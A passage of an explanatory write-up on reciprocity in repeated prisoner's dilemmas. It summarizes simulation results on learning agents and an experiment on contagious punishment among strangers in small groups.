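Playing in pairs does not by itself restore one agent's influence over a learner. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026), each of 2,500 agents played a separate repeated prisoner's dilemma with every other agent. Each agent had one probability of cooperating after a partner cooperated and another after a partner defected. It used the same two probabilities with every partner and adjusted them to increase its average payoff across all its games.

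A learner gains by cooperating more with any one partner only if that partner's responsiveness exceeds c/b, which was one half in the main simulations. But each partner counts for only 1/2,500 of the learner's average. Even if a reciprocator directs its whole response at one learner, the learner will still mostly adapt to the other games.

When all agents learned at the same rate, the population ended up always defecting. When their rates varied widely, the population reached generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that nearly always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. In both cases, the agents first stopped forgiving defections. Where rates varied, the slow learners lost less of their willingness to reciprocate during this stage and later drew the others towards cooperation.

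The equations show how a minority could do this. Once almost nobody forgives defections, a partner's pull on a learner's willingness to reciprocate is proportional to

(bβ₂ − c)(1 + β₂)/(1 − β₁β₂)²,

where β₁ is the learner's responsiveness and β₂ the partner's. The table uses this formula to compare the pull of one almost perfect reciprocator with the opposite pull of unconditional defectors.

| Learner's own responsiveness | Defectors that one reciprocator offsets |
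|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 49 |
| 0.95 | 740 |

Two strong reciprocators can remain in mutual cooperation or mutual defection for a long time, so a small change in how reliably one of them reciprocates has a large effect on their payoffs. A lone reciprocator can therefore have considerable influence over a learner who already reciprocates, even in a large population, but it has very little over a defector. If everyone else is either an almost perfect reciprocator or a defector, a defector starts to learn reciprocity only when reciprocators make up about a third of the population (more than 800 of the 2,500).

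Limiting agents to fixed neighbours would change how many others must reciprocate, but not what share of them. With the same payoffs, a defector with two neighbours would need one of them to reciprocate, and a defector with ten would need four. This is a prediction, because Wolfe and Plotkin did not put their agents on a network.

Wolfe and Plotkin found that disturbing even a single agent can destabilise a population at generous tit-for-tat, where everyone's responsiveness equals c/b and so no agent gains or loses by cooperating more. Over 500 simulations with larger random disturbances, populations with varied learning rates always recovered, while those with uniform rates never did.

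A larger population can help cooperation. When the researchers added a little random noise to each update, a population with uniform learning rates also reached a generous form of tit-for-tat, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection. The noise presumably helped the population by keeping its strategies more varied than a pair's can be.

### Small groups of strangers

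Small groups help reciprocity much less if their members keep changing. *Group size and cooperation among strangers* (Duffy and Xie, 2016) studies a population of 12 whose members play anonymously in new random groups each round. Everyone follows a contagious strategy, cooperating until someone in their group defects and then defecting in every later round, whoever their partners are.

Duffy and Xie found that players who are patient enough can sustain cooperation more easily in larger groups, because defection spreads faster and a defector has less time to exploit unsuspecting strangers. In a population of 12 playing in pairs, the number of defectors can at most double each round, so one defection takes at least four rounds to affect everyone. In groups of six, it affects six people after one round and almost certainly all 12 after two.

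The table shows how large the temptation to defect can be before cooperation breaks down, at a discount factor of 0.75. Full cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1 at every group size, and the temptation is the extra amount a player always gains by defecting. The value for a fixed pair comes from applying the same payoffs to two players who never change partners.

| Who plays together | Largest temptation |
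|---|---|
| New random pairs each round | 0.40 |
| New random groups of six each round | 0.65 |
| All 12 people every round | 0.75 |
| The same pair every round | 0.75 |

To test the theory, the researchers set the temptation at 0.5 and had 22 students each play with 11 computer-controlled players. The students knew that these players followed the contagious strategy. The students cooperated in 36% of rounds in pairs and 80% in groups of six. In the second half of the session, the rate rose to 87% in groups of six but hardly changed in pairs.

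This is good evidence that people understood the threat, but not that one reciprocator has more influence in a larger group. To remove any doubt about what the others would do, the design made all 11 of them computer players that were certain to spread the punishment.

If only one of the 11 others retaliated, a defector in random pairs would have a 1/11 chance of meeting that player in the next round. The threat would be as diluted as one member's response to the average of 11 co-players in a single large group. In a fixed pair, the defector is certain to meet the person they defected against in the next round. Duffy and Xie cite an experiment by Duffy and Ochs (2009) in which cooperation developed in fixed pairs as people gained experience, but not in anonymous pairs that changed every round.
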